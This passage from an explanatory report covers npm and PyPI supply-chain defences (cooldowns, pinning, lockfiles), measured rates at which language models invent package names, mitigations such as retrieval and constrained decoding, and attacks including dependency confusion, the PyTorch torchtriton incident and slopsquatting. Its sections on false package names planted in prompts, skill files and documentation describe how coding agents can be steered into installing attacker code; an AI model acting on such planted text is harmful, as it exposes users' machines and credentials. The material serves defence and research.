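Lockfiles also helped with the cleanup. CISA told organizations to search them for affected packages, including those nested in the dependency tree, and to pin npm packages to known safe releases from before September 16. It also told them to replace all developer credentials immediately, since stolen credentials can still be used after the package is removed. The pinning advice was an emergency response to a known outbreak, so it doesn't show whether projects should always pin.

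### Does waiting work?

CISA's notice doesn't say when the infected releases were removed, so the worm is weak evidence for how long a project should wait. In another, better-documented attack that month, someone obtained a maintainer's credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these versions were public for roughly two hours. A project that waited a day before installing new releases would not have installed them.

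This kind of rule is called a cooldown. GitHub reviewed 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. The malicious releases of axios, Solana web3.js, ua-parser-js and Ledger Connect Kit disappeared within hours.

He et al. cite an older study in which malicious packages took an average of 209 days to be taken down. The two findings need not conflict, because widely reported incidents mostly involve popular packages, which many people and automated scanners watch, while an average over all malicious packages can include obscure ones that hardly anyone examines. A few very long cases can also raise an average substantially. A three-day wait is therefore likely to help more with well-known packages than with little-used ones deep in the dependency tree.

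The delay works only if maintainers, researchers or scanners examine the release before it ends. GitHub acknowledges that cooldowns do little against compromised build systems, dormant backdoors or sabotage by a maintainer. An attacker who knows that projects wait three days also has a reason to keep malicious code inactive for four, although scanners can find it before it activates.

A cooldown also delays releases that fix security flaws. Three extra days matter little for most flaws, since many are hard to exploit in practice, whereas malicious code can do damage as soon as it runs. But attackers exploit some flaws as soon as they become public, and a cooldown without an exception would delay those fixes when a project most needs them.

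### The argument over pins

Pinning seems to offer the same protection without a time limit, because a pin keeps out every new release. Pins also make builds easier to repeat and prevent new releases from accidentally breaking the software. In a survey that He and colleagues cite, 17 experts and 134 developers ranked pinning among the top three safeguards against supply chain attacks relative to cost. npm projects have pinned more of their dependencies since about 2020.

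He and colleagues tested the security argument by simulation. For each of their 20,000 projects, they copied the manifest, pinned every direct dependency in the copy, and compared what npm would have installed from the original and the copy. They assumed that nobody updated the manifest during the year.

| Average per project | Original manifest | All direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency declarations that accept a range | 432.4 | 427.8 |
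| Dependencies with known flaws | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in several versions | 22.4 | 23.5 |

The first row is the study's measure of exposure to malicious updates, because a new release can enter a project wherever a declaration accepts a range of versions. Pinning reduced this exposure by only 1%, while the number of dependencies with known flaws rose by 27%. A project controls only its own manifest, and nearly all the ranges are in the manifests of its transitive packages.

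The effect also depended on the size of the dependency tree. In the paper's statistical model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of ranges by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages in the tree. Pinning therefore leads to about 17% fewer ranges with 50 packages and about 9% fewer with 150, but about 6% more with 1,000. The paper puts the break-even point at 498 packages, which 26% of the GitHub projects exceeded.

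Pinning a package can add version ranges to an npm project's dependency tree, because npm may install two versions of a package when requirements conflict. Suppose two packages need the same date library. If both accept a range of versions, npm can usually find one that suits them. If the project pins one of the two packages to an old release that needs an older date library, npm may have to install two versions of the library. Each version can bring in further packages with ranges of their own. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so a pin is more likely to cause an installation error than to enlarge the tree.

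*Pinning Is Futile* simulates pins in the manifest without a lockfile, so its result is narrower than its title. For applications such as websites, He and colleagues recommend committing a lockfile, which also fixes the versions of transitive packages. Only 44% of the GitHub projects in their data had committed one. Their measure counts openings for an attack rather than attacks. The count rises if npm installs two copies of a library, both specified with version ranges, although an attacker who controlled the library could perhaps have reached the project through one copy anyway.

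The simulation's result also depends on the assumption that nobody updates the pins. A team that reviewed new releases and moved its pins forward every week would have fewer known flaws than the simulation shows, but it would have to keep doing that work.

Evidence on known flaws in other ecosystems also favours version ranges. *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies* (Rahman, Marley and colleagues, 2025) studied npm, PyPI and Cargo and estimated how likely a dependency was to become outdated or vulnerable under each kind of version rule. Ranges that accept any later version, including new major ones, were least likely to leave a dependency outdated. Ranges that accept minor and patch releases, such as npm's `^1.0.4`, were least likely to leave it vulnerable. This difference is a small point against always wanting the newest version.

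Rahman and colleagues also found that `^`-style ranges were the most common kind among the outdated and vulnerable dependencies, probably because such ranges are popular. A rule that most projects use can account for most of the bad cases even if it has the lowest rate of them.

Pins can be out of date from the start. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) describes a Java library whose maintainers published it with the package jackson-databind pinned to version 2.10.0, although the compatible 2.11.0 was already available. An agent that writes a Maven version from memory can easily pin an outdated one too, and that version stays in place until somebody edits the pin.

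### Protecting the packages that others depend on

He and colleagues also asked whether a few maintainers could protect everyone else. They modelled an attack on a package chosen at random from npm's 1,000 most influential. Without any defence, the attack would affect 1.93% of all npm downloads on average. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update, that average would fall by 30%. If they could also pin their transitive dependencies for everyone who installs their packages, it would fall by 76%.

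These figures are optimistic because the model assumes that the 100 maintainers recognize every malicious update and adopt every good one without delay. The stronger defence would also require npm to honour lockfiles that packages publish, but npm 12 stopped reading these files (`npm-shrinkwrap.json`). Publishers who want to pin the versions of their dependencies must now bundle copies of them with their own packages and take responsibility for updating the copies.

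### Who uses cooldowns?

Until mid-2026, few projects had chosen a cooldown in Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing dependency updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 1,462 active repositories with a working Dependabot configuration among the 10,000 most popular on GitHub. Between July 2025, when the option became generally available, and the end of April 2026, 135 of these (9%) adopted a cooldown.

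Adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026. The attack on axios at the end of March may explain part of this, but Tanaka and colleagues did not try to isolate its effect. Adopters tended to have more contributors and to receive more update pull requests from Dependabot.

The maintainers gave a reason in 92 of the 135 cases, and 83 of those reasons involved security. In 43 cases, they adopted the rule because of a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for suspicious patterns. This is an encouraging sign for automatic checks, but it makes the adoption figures weak evidence of how carefully people weighed the drawbacks.

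Most adopters kept the rule simple. Counting each package ecosystem in a repository separately gives 251 configurations. Of these, 244 set a general delay, which was seven days in 64% of cases. Fewer than one in ten set a different delay for major, minor or patch releases, and only five exempted specific packages from the wait. Maintainers' reasons for these exemptions included trusting their own organization's packages and needing quick fixes for cryptographic libraries.

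No repository's maintainers abandoned cooldowns entirely during the study. In a few repositories, they removed the setting for some packages, mostly because Dependabot didn't yet support it for those packages and had stopped proposing updates. They later restored it in nearly all of these repositories. When maintainers changed the length of the general delay, they always raised it, from three or four days to seven.

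In July 2026, GitHub made a cooldown the default in Dependabot, which now waits until a release has been public for at least three days before it proposes an ordinary update (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Projects can set another period or opt out. Tanaka and colleagues point out that their data don't show whether three days or seven is better. These sources include no measurement of how many infections cooldowns prevented, so arguments for a particular length rely on how quickly people found past attacks.

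The default has limited reach. Only about one in six of the popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues checked had a Dependabot configuration. More importantly for coding agents, the delay applies only to pull requests that Dependabot opens. An agent that runs `npm install` in the same project fetches packages directly, so the delay doesn't affect it.

A delay set in the package manager applies to both people and agents. npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun, which install JavaScript packages, offer this option, as does the Python tool uv. Renovate, another update bot, added a waiting period in 2019, before the recent attacks. It did so because npm allowed maintainers to withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break builds in projects that had already adopted the release.

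### Urgent fixes and conflicting rules

Dependabot exempts security updates from its default delay and proposes them immediately. This removes much of the drawback that Sharma and colleagues object to, since fixes for published flaws don't have to wait. But the exemption applies only if somebody has published an advisory. If maintainers fix a flaw and mention it only in their release notes, the release waits like any other. Teams that use a package manager's own delay need to check whether it has a similar exemption and, if it doesn't, decide who may lift the delay in an emergency.

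Even an urgent fix reaches the project only after someone updates the lockfile. Updating only the affected package is usually enough. An agent that regenerates the whole file to install the fix may also bring in dozens of unrelated releases, some of them perhaps too new for anyone to have examined.

A rule that requires the latest version can also conflict with a waiting period for new releases. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, blocks an agent from pinning anything older than the latest release, while a package manager with a three-day cooldown will not install a release that came out yesterday. With both rules in force, no exact pin is acceptable until the new release is three days old. A version range avoids the conflict because YUL accepts a range that includes the latest release, and the package manager can install an older version within that range and record it in the lockfile.

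## How often do models name packages that do not exist?

Pins, lockfiles and cooldowns control which release of a package a project installs, but a language model can also name a package that nobody has published. In April 2026, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names given by five models from four companies matched no published package. The best commercial models of 2024 had similar rates, and small models that people run on their own computers still have much higher ones. All these rates come from single answers given without tools, so they are a poor guide to how often a coding agent ends up with a nonexistent package name.

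An invented package name is more dangerous than an invented version number, because anyone can register most unused names on npm or PyPI and publish code under them.

### What counts as a hallucinated name

A package name is hallucinated if no package with that name existed when the model gave it. The name still counts as hallucinated if somebody registers it later, even though a search of the registry will then find a package. The name of a real package that doesn't suit the task is not a hallucination.

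Hallucinated packages are hard to count in Python because a package and the module inside it can have different names. For example, programmers install the package scikit-learn but import it with `import sklearn`. A researcher who looks up import names in a list of packages can easily count correct imports like this one as hallucinations. But a model that uses a module name in an install command may be naming a package that does not exist, because the package manager looks for a package with exactly that name.

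### The 2024 baseline

Later work builds on *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024). They gave 16 models coding questions in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages.

Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so the researchers got most of the package names by asking the models. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, then repeated the original question and asked which packages the task needed. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from the registry's package list from January 10, 2024.

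The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of nonexistent names was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. All three commercial models were versions of OpenAI's GPT, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The lowest rate among the open-source models was 13.63%.

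Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security, August 2025) call their rates a lower bound because somebody may have registered some of the invented names before the date of the list. A different error could have inflated the rates. Python's standard library modules come with the language, and most are not in the PyPI registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that counting these modules as hallucinations raised Python rates by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points in their tests of small models. They did not recount the 2024 data, so the size of the error there is unknown.

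Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether models repeat the names they invent. They took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can find the repeated names in advance by asking a model likely questions several times. However, 81% of the invented names were unique to a single model.

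### Five newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and got 199,840 answers. The figures here are from the paper's fourth version, published in November 2026, which replaces the earlier versions' numbers.

Churilov collected names from install commands and import lines and looked them up in the live registries in November. A name counted as absent only if two different lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also checked the creation dates of packages that existed, and still counted a name as a hallucination if its package was registered after the model's answer.

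The paper reports the percentage of package mentions that are invented, which measures how reliable a model's package names are, and the percentage of answers with at least one invented name, which measures how often a user will encounter one. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that mention 80 packages in total, and three of those packages don't exist. The rate per mention is 3 out of 80, or 3.75%. If two of the three invented names are in the same answer, only two of the 100 answers are affected, so the rate per answer is 2%.

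| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of answers | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

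Between one answer in 47 and one in 30 contained an invented name, depending on the model. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest rate per answer, mainly because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Counting only answers with usable code, its rate was about 3.1%, compared with 2.4% for Haiku and 2.7% for DeepSeek. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, so its normal rate may be different.

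The differences in the rate per mention among Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are small enough to be due to chance. Haiku's lead over Sonnet, a larger model from the same company, is probably not due to chance, but Churilov has no explanation for it.

### Have models improved since 2024?

Churilov concludes that the newer models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, and that open models have caught up. The first conclusion relies on a loose comparison, because most package names in 2024 came from asking models to list packages, while those in 2026 came from the code itself. A model asked for a list may invent names to fill it, which would make the older rates look worse. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data.

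The second conclusion depends on one model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study. Small open models still name nonexistent packages at high rates. Djire and colleagues asked eight of them, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to list packages for 4,000 tasks in four languages, and the overall rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for a small Qwen model. Churilov likewise limits the finding to leading models.

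### How corrections lowered the rates

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported hallucination rates about a quarter higher than the current, corrected ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of hallucinated mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed mentions, 189 came from correct import lines in which the imported name differed from the package name. Another 51 referred to packages that already existed but were missing from the old list, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a package name. The other 12 were uncertain cases and a spelling variant.

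Some correct imports are probably still counted as hallucinations. Churilov matched modules to packages using a table of about 1,157 common import names, which misses less common cases where the module and package names differ.

### Python and JavaScript

In 2024, models invented more names in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%). In Churilov's results, all five models invented more in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points per mention. Churilov suggests that models have learned npm's fairly uniform naming but still make mistakes with Python, where names may contain underscores, dots or hyphens and a package's name may differ from its module's.

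Part of the reversal may come from the method. The remaining miscounted imports are all in Python, because a JavaScript import normally uses the package's own name. Reading names from code therefore inflates Python's rate, a problem that asking models for a list avoids. When Djire and colleagues asked models to list packages, the average rates were almost equal, at 22.2% for Python and 23.4% for JavaScript. Those models were much smaller, so the comparison is only suggestive.

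### The names that all five models invent

Churilov found 2,282 different hallucinated names, 104 of which came from all five models. These 104 names make up less than 5% of the total but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 hallucinated mentions, or 42%. Of the 104 names, 88 are Python names.

An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of every model in the test, so Churilov recommends that future studies report the overlap between models as well as a rate for each one. Not all the names are available, however. Four are npm names that begin with `@ember/`, a prefix reserved for the organization behind the web framework Ember. The registries also block some names. How often models produce such names does not show whether anyone has registered them.

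Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ by a single character from a package that exists. This is partly to be expected, because PyPI has about 857,000 names. Churilov uses the one-character measure because allowing two different characters matched 81 of the 104 names to existing packages.

The large overlap is consistent with the 2024 finding that most names came from a single model. A few names in Churilov's data recur in every model's answers, but most are missing from at least one, and any two models shared on average only about 22% of their combined names.

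### Why models invent names

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and Churilov suggests that they pick up the same mistakes from it. If tutorials refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, a model can learn that name and put it into an install command. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far. Ember's documentation tells programmers to import modules such as `@ember/service`, which looks like an npm package name. But Ember ships these modules inside its main package, so there is nothing to install under that name. Churilov didn't test either explanation.

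Spracklen and colleagues' experiments suggest that many invented package names are the model's most probable output rather than the result of unlucky random draws. Models generate text in pieces called tokens, choosing each from a range of possibilities with different probabilities. If unlucky draws caused most invented names, excluding improbable tokens should have reduced the rate, but it slightly increased it. Randomness can still add errors. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, increased the rate, sharply so at high values.

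The amount written about a package probably matters too. In 2024, every model did worse on questions about topics and packages that had been popular in 2023. Churilov's models also did worse on the 2023 questions, where 3.1% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, compared with 2.3% for older Stack Overflow questions. These models' training data almost certainly extends past 2023, so the newer result is unlikely to be due to the packages being too new for the training data. A simpler explanation is that less material exists about packages that became popular recently.

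The share of package names that were invented was about twice as high for questions written by a language model as for questions from Stack Overflow. The model-written questions were based on package descriptions, so they may cover more specialized tasks. The average rate therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a team that works with obscure libraries should expect a higher rate than one that builds ordinary websites.

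### A much higher figure for Rust

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports that 22.23% of the packages, or crates, in model-written Rust code did not exist. The researchers gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and extracted 48,494 crate names from the code.

This figure is not comparable with Churilov's. The researchers found that 45.47% of the hallucinations were names of real Rust modules, mostly from the standard library, that the model had treated as crates. Mentioning a crate in Rust code also doesn't download it unless the project declares it in its manifest, and the study didn't look at manifests.

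Even the remaining names may include many counting errors. One of the study's rules treats whatever comes before a double colon as a possible crate, but Rust programs also put short names for correctly imported modules there. Five of the ten most common "hallucinated" names are standard Rust types with a stray letter t in front, apparently because the extraction program misread a tab character.

Errors of this kind would explain why Zheng and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its temperature made a significant difference. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters had a rate of 20.41%, and one with 32 billion had 20.07%. Djire and colleagues, who asked models to list crates and so had no code to misread, found large differences. Their rate for Rust was 63.1% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 33.7% for one with 3 billion. Small models clearly invent Rust crates,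 but the 22.23% is weak evidence about large ones.

### From a single answer to an agent

Spracklen et al. and Churilov measured how often models name nonexistent packages in a single answer, without looking anything up. Their rates apply most directly to people who copy install commands from a chat. Churilov excluded agents because an agent with access to a registry might avoid these mistakes altogether.

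An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for the right name. Lookup tools greatly reduced invented version numbers in Sonatype's tests, and package names are just as easy to look up. The share of invented names that remain in an agent's finished work is therefore probably well below 4%.

This correction stops working once somebody has registered the invented name, because the install command then succeeds and the agent gets no error. To notice the problem, the agent would have to check that the package is the one it meant, not just that the name exists. The rate at which models invent names therefore still matters for agents, since it determines how often they depend on this check.

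### Giving the model better information

Several groups have tried to stop models from inventing package names. The simplest methods leave the model unchanged and alter its instructions or how it chooses tokens. In one such method, retrieval, a program searches the registry for packages whose descriptions match the task and adds the best matches to the prompt. When Djire and colleagues tested retrieval on their eight small models, the average rate of invented names fell from 29.7% to 18.1%, the largest improvement among the seven defences they compared.

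Retrieval lowered the average rate, but not in every language. The rate fell by 10.7 percentage points in Python and by more than 20 in Ruby and Rust. In JavaScript, it rose for seven of the eight models, by 12.7 points on average. For one small Gemma model, the JavaScript rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm search index or its settings. Anyone who adds retrieval should measure its effect in each language before relying on it.

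Models can also check their own answers. In the 2024 study, three of four models were more than 75% accurate at telling real package names from ones they had invented. When Djire and colleagues had models review and revise their lists, the average rate of invented names fell to 25.6%. The models best at checking themselves accounted for most of the improvement. Llama 8B improved in all four languages, while some other models got worse.

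Always choosing the most probable token also reduced the average rate to 25.6%, and it adds no overhead. Three of the four more elaborate ways of choosing tokens did not lower the average. Because a model can achieve a low rate by recommending hardly any packages, Djire and colleagues also scored how relevant the recommendations were. The simple method had the best balance of a low rate and relevance.

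None of these defences was reliable when the prompt already contained a false name. The researchers told the models to install and use packages that did not exist. Without a defence, 46.6% to 92.5% of the package names in the answers did not exist. Retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language, but the rates usually stayed high. An agent that reads a false name in documentation may therefore repeat it.

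### Changing the model

Further training can reduce the rate much more, but it may make the model worse at programming. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two models on answers without invented package names. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the retrained models and reported in *PackMonitor* that the rate for DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, had fallen from 16.1% to 2.7%. But the share of problems it solved in HumanEval, a standard programming test, had also fallen, from 72.6% to 45.7%.

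Model editing tries to avoid the damage by changing only a small part of the model. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BOUND. BOUND first finds the five parts of the network that most influence whether the model chooses a real or an invented name. It then uses 50 questions to train a small addition to those parts, to make real names more likely and invented ones less likely while keeping other behaviour the same.

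The researchers tested BOUND on three open models, using questions that had produced invented names in more than half of the attempts. On questions outside the training set, the average rate of invented names fell from 44.2% to 15.3% when the models listed packages. It fell less when they wrote install commands, from 33.4% to 22.0%, and least when they wrote code, from 26.2% to 22.8%. Coding ability hardly changed. Some older editing methods had lower rates, but mostly because the edited models had almost stopped naming real packages.

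The starting rates are so high because the researchers selected difficult questions. DeepSeek-Coder's rate of naming nonexistent packages was 8.4% in one of PackMonitor's tests, 16.1% on the 2024 questions and 44.1% on those chosen for BOUND. Because the same model's rate varies this much between tests, comparing the percentage reductions in different papers can't show which remedy is best.

### Allowing only real names

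PackMonitor prevents a model from writing an invented package name after an install command. It uses PyPI's published list of all its packages, which contained 706,618 names at the time of the tests. While the model writes, a program checks for `pip install` inside a block of code. It intervenes only after that command, by blocking any next token that cannot lead to a name on the list.

PackMonitor restricts the model to package names on a list by giving every other continuation a probability of zero. If the model has written `pip install pand`, for instance, it can only continue toward `pandas` or another listed name that starts with `pand`. It can end the name only when the name is a complete entry on the list.

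The rate fell to zero for all five models in the tests, as it must if the list is complete and the program recognizes every install command. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, and scores on HumanEval did not change. Building the structure that holds the list takes about four seconds and is necessary only when the list changes.

The guarantee doesn't cover agents, or package names in manifests, CI workflows and other files. The researchers tested the method only with `pip install`, in a chat setting, on older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method also needs control over how the model chooses tokens, which the company running a commercial model has but its customers usually don't.

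With PackMonitor, a model can still name the wrong package. When PackMonitor blocks an invented name, the model has to produce another name from the official list, and the paper doesn't measure how often that is the package the user needed. More than half of the names that Churilov's five models all invented are one character away from the name of an existing package, so the nearest permitted name may belong to an unrelated project or an impostor. If an attacker registers an invented name, that name enters the official list at the next update, and PackMonitor then allows it.

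## What have attackers done with confusable and hallucinated package names?

Attackers have published packages under misspelled names since at least 2017. In 2022, someone uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as a package in another registry and used it to collect files from strangers' machines. There is less evidence of attacks using hallucinated names. Researchers have registered a few of these names and recorded downloads, and in 2026 someone published malware under one. No documented case yet shows that anyone installed malware because a model had invented its name.

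### Whose mistake does each attack rely on?

In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a package under a name easily mistaken for a popular one and waits for people to mistype or misremember the real name. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* gives the example of `crossenv`, which an attacker published on npm in 2017 to catch people looking for `cross-env`. npm now rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones.

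Dependency confusion relies on misconfigured package tools. A company's developers spell the name of a private package correctly, but the tool fetches a public package with the same name.

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that a language model has hallucinated, and people or agents who follow the model's suggestion install the attacker's code. Nesbitt traces the word to an April 2025 conversation in which Seth Larson suggested it.

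One package can exploit more than one of these mistakes. More than half of the names that all five of Churilov's models invented are one character away from a real package, so a person could also type them by accident. The distinction still matters for defence because, as Durnas points out, a rule against similar names doesn't block an invented name that resembles no existing package.

### Why a package tool may fetch the public copy

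Many companies keep their internal packages in a private registry. SLSA (2024), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, describes a common setup in which build tools check the private registry first and use a public one only if the package isn't there. If every tool followed this order, a public package with the same name as an internal one would rarely be installed.

But according to Nesbitt, some tools check the public registry first, and others compare all the copies they find and take the highest version. Suppose the shop from the earlier example has a private package at version 1.2.0, and a stranger publishes one with the same name on npm as version 99.0.0. A tool that takes the highest version will install the stranger's package, even though the manifest is correct.

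pip, the standard package manager for Python, works this way when someone uses its `--extra-index-url` option to add a second registry. It searches both registries and installs the highest version from either, as Willison (2021) noted. A coding agent could create this exposure while fixing an ordinary error. If pip can't find a private package, the agent might add the company's registry with that option. The installation would then succeed, but from then on pip would compare the private package with anything a stranger put on PyPI under the same name.

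### Birsan's disclosure

In February 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that he could get companies' systems to install and run his code by publishing packages on public registries under the names of their internal packages. Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reports that he breached 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws.

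Birsan first had to know the internal package names. According to Nesbitt, he found them in manifests, error messages and code that companies had exposed by accident. An attacker has to repeat this search for each company, which limits how many they can target.

### The PyTorch incident

Between December 25 and 30, 2022, Linux users who installed the nightly build of PyTorch with pip also received code from someone outside the project. PyTorch is a widely used machine learning package, and its nightly build is a daily test version. The build depended on `torchtriton`, a package the project published in its own public registry rather than on PyPI. Someone had uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and pip installed that one because PyPI took precedence (PyTorch, 2022).

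The copy contained a program that collected information about the machine, including environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. It also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It sent all of this to an outside server. The program ran only when other code imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default, so many people who installed the package may have had no data stolen. Users of the stable version of PyTorch never received the package.

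The uploader later denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to the security company Wiz (2022). If that is true, the upload would have been an unannounced experiment like Birsan's, but it took people's private files without their consent.

The copy was available for about five days, so a seven-day cooldown would have kept it out, but a three-day cooldown would have expired before anyone reported it.

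### Defences against dependency confusion

The PyTorch project renamed its package to `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody else could repeat the attack. Reserving a name is a simple defence, but a company with hundreds of internal packages would have to reserve every name, and outsiders would then be able to see them.

npm has a tidier solution. Days after Birsan's disclosure, GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) advised companies to put internal packages in a scope, a reserved prefix such as `@ember/` under which outsiders can't publish. GitHub also recommended keeping a settings file called `.npmrc` in each project, which can tell npm what registry to use. This protection is only as reliable as the file, and an agent can edit it.

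Companies that use pip can replace the usual registry with `--index-url` instead of adding to it with `--extra-index-url`. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks, notes that companies had to make repairs one repository or build at a time. A company can therefore fix most of its projects and still have one that fetches the public copy.

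A general fix for Python has been slow to arrive. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) proposed that registries publish extra data to help tools tell whether two packages with the same name belong together. The proposal was still provisional in February 2026. According to its acceptance notice, this is because it does not require installers to use the data, so it can succeed only if a real installer does.

Lockfiles help too. If a project's npm lockfile records a private package's address and checksum, a strict install will not replace that package with a public copy published later. The risk returns when somebody adds the package to a new project or regenerates the lockfile.

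### A test package with thousands of downloads

The best-known experiment with a hallucinated package name involved `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a real command-line tool called that, but people install it as part of the `huggingface_hub` package. Models repeatedly generated instructions to install `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist on PyPI. In December 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under that name.

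Lanyado reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Automated scanners download every new package, so Lanyado also uploaded a dummy package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners, and described the 30,000 as authentic. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 from December to March, and notes that bad advice on forums or users' own errors could have caused the downloads.

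User error is quite likely in this case, because someone who has used the real `huggingface-cli` command could easily guess that the package has the same name. Comparing downloads with those of the nonsense-named dummy package can't distinguish these people from those who followed a model's suggestion. The 30,000 downloads may also represent fewer than 30,000 people, since a server that rebuilds a project every hour may download the package each time.

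The experiment did show that the wrong name could enter the documentation of established organizations. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reported that, by February 2024, the installation instructions for Alibaba's GraphTranslator research project told readers to install Lanyado's package. Anyone who followed them would have installed it, even without using a model. Hugging Face had also used the wrong name in one of its projects and removed it after Lanyado got in touch.

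### A name that spread through skill files

The evidence that a model invented the name is stronger for `react-codeshift`, but that package had far fewer downloads. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traces the name in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* to a single change to a GitHub repository on October 17, 2025. The change added 47 AI-written skills, which are files of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of them included an instruction to run `react-codeshift` with npx, an npm command that can download and run a package in one step.

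The package did not exist. Eriksen thinks the model combined the names of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. When he registered the name on January 14, 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. Nearly all of them were direct copies of the original, so the 237 appearances go back to one mistake. One user had put the file into more than 30 repositories, and none of the 237 was a widely used project.

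Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he considers normal for scanners and mirrors (servers that copy the registry). Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads. Downloads of other unused names he had registered dropped to zero after the first day, so he attributes the remaining downloads to agents following the skills.

That is plausible, but download counts don't show whether an agent or a person trying out a skill ran the command, and 12 downloads in five days is a small number from which to infer a cause. The case is better evidence that an invented name can last. Once the name is in a file that people copy, it can keep spreading even if newer models would no longer invent it.

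Unpublished package names also appear in documentation unrelated to skills. Eriksen writes in *npx Confusion* that he began looking for them after he found that the instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, involved running a package that nobody had published. An attacker who registers such a name benefits from a maintainer's oversight, and the victims may include agents that read the instructions.

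### Malware under a plausible name

The npm package `unused-imports` contained harmful code, but it is unclear whether its author chose the name because models invent it. The real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, an add-on for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code. The harmful package was part of a campaign that Koi Security disclosed in October 2025 and called PhantomRaven. Koi counted 126 packages in the campaign, with more than 86,000 downloads in total.

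Koi says the author chose names that AI assistants hallucinate, and that some victims installed the packages because an AI recommended them. However, its report includes no test in which a model produced the names, and no record of a conversation that led to an installation. Durnas also considers slopsquatting likely, but acknowledges that nobody can prove why the author chose the names.

Human error is another possible explanation, because ESLint lets people leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in its settings, and someone might copy the short name from there into an install command. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) reports 88 more packages in the campaign. It calls the strategy slopsquatting, but describes some of the names as a bet that developers would leave out a prefix. Other names imitated a company's private packages, which is dependency confusion. The attacker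 seems to have tried to exploit any kind of mistake that might work.

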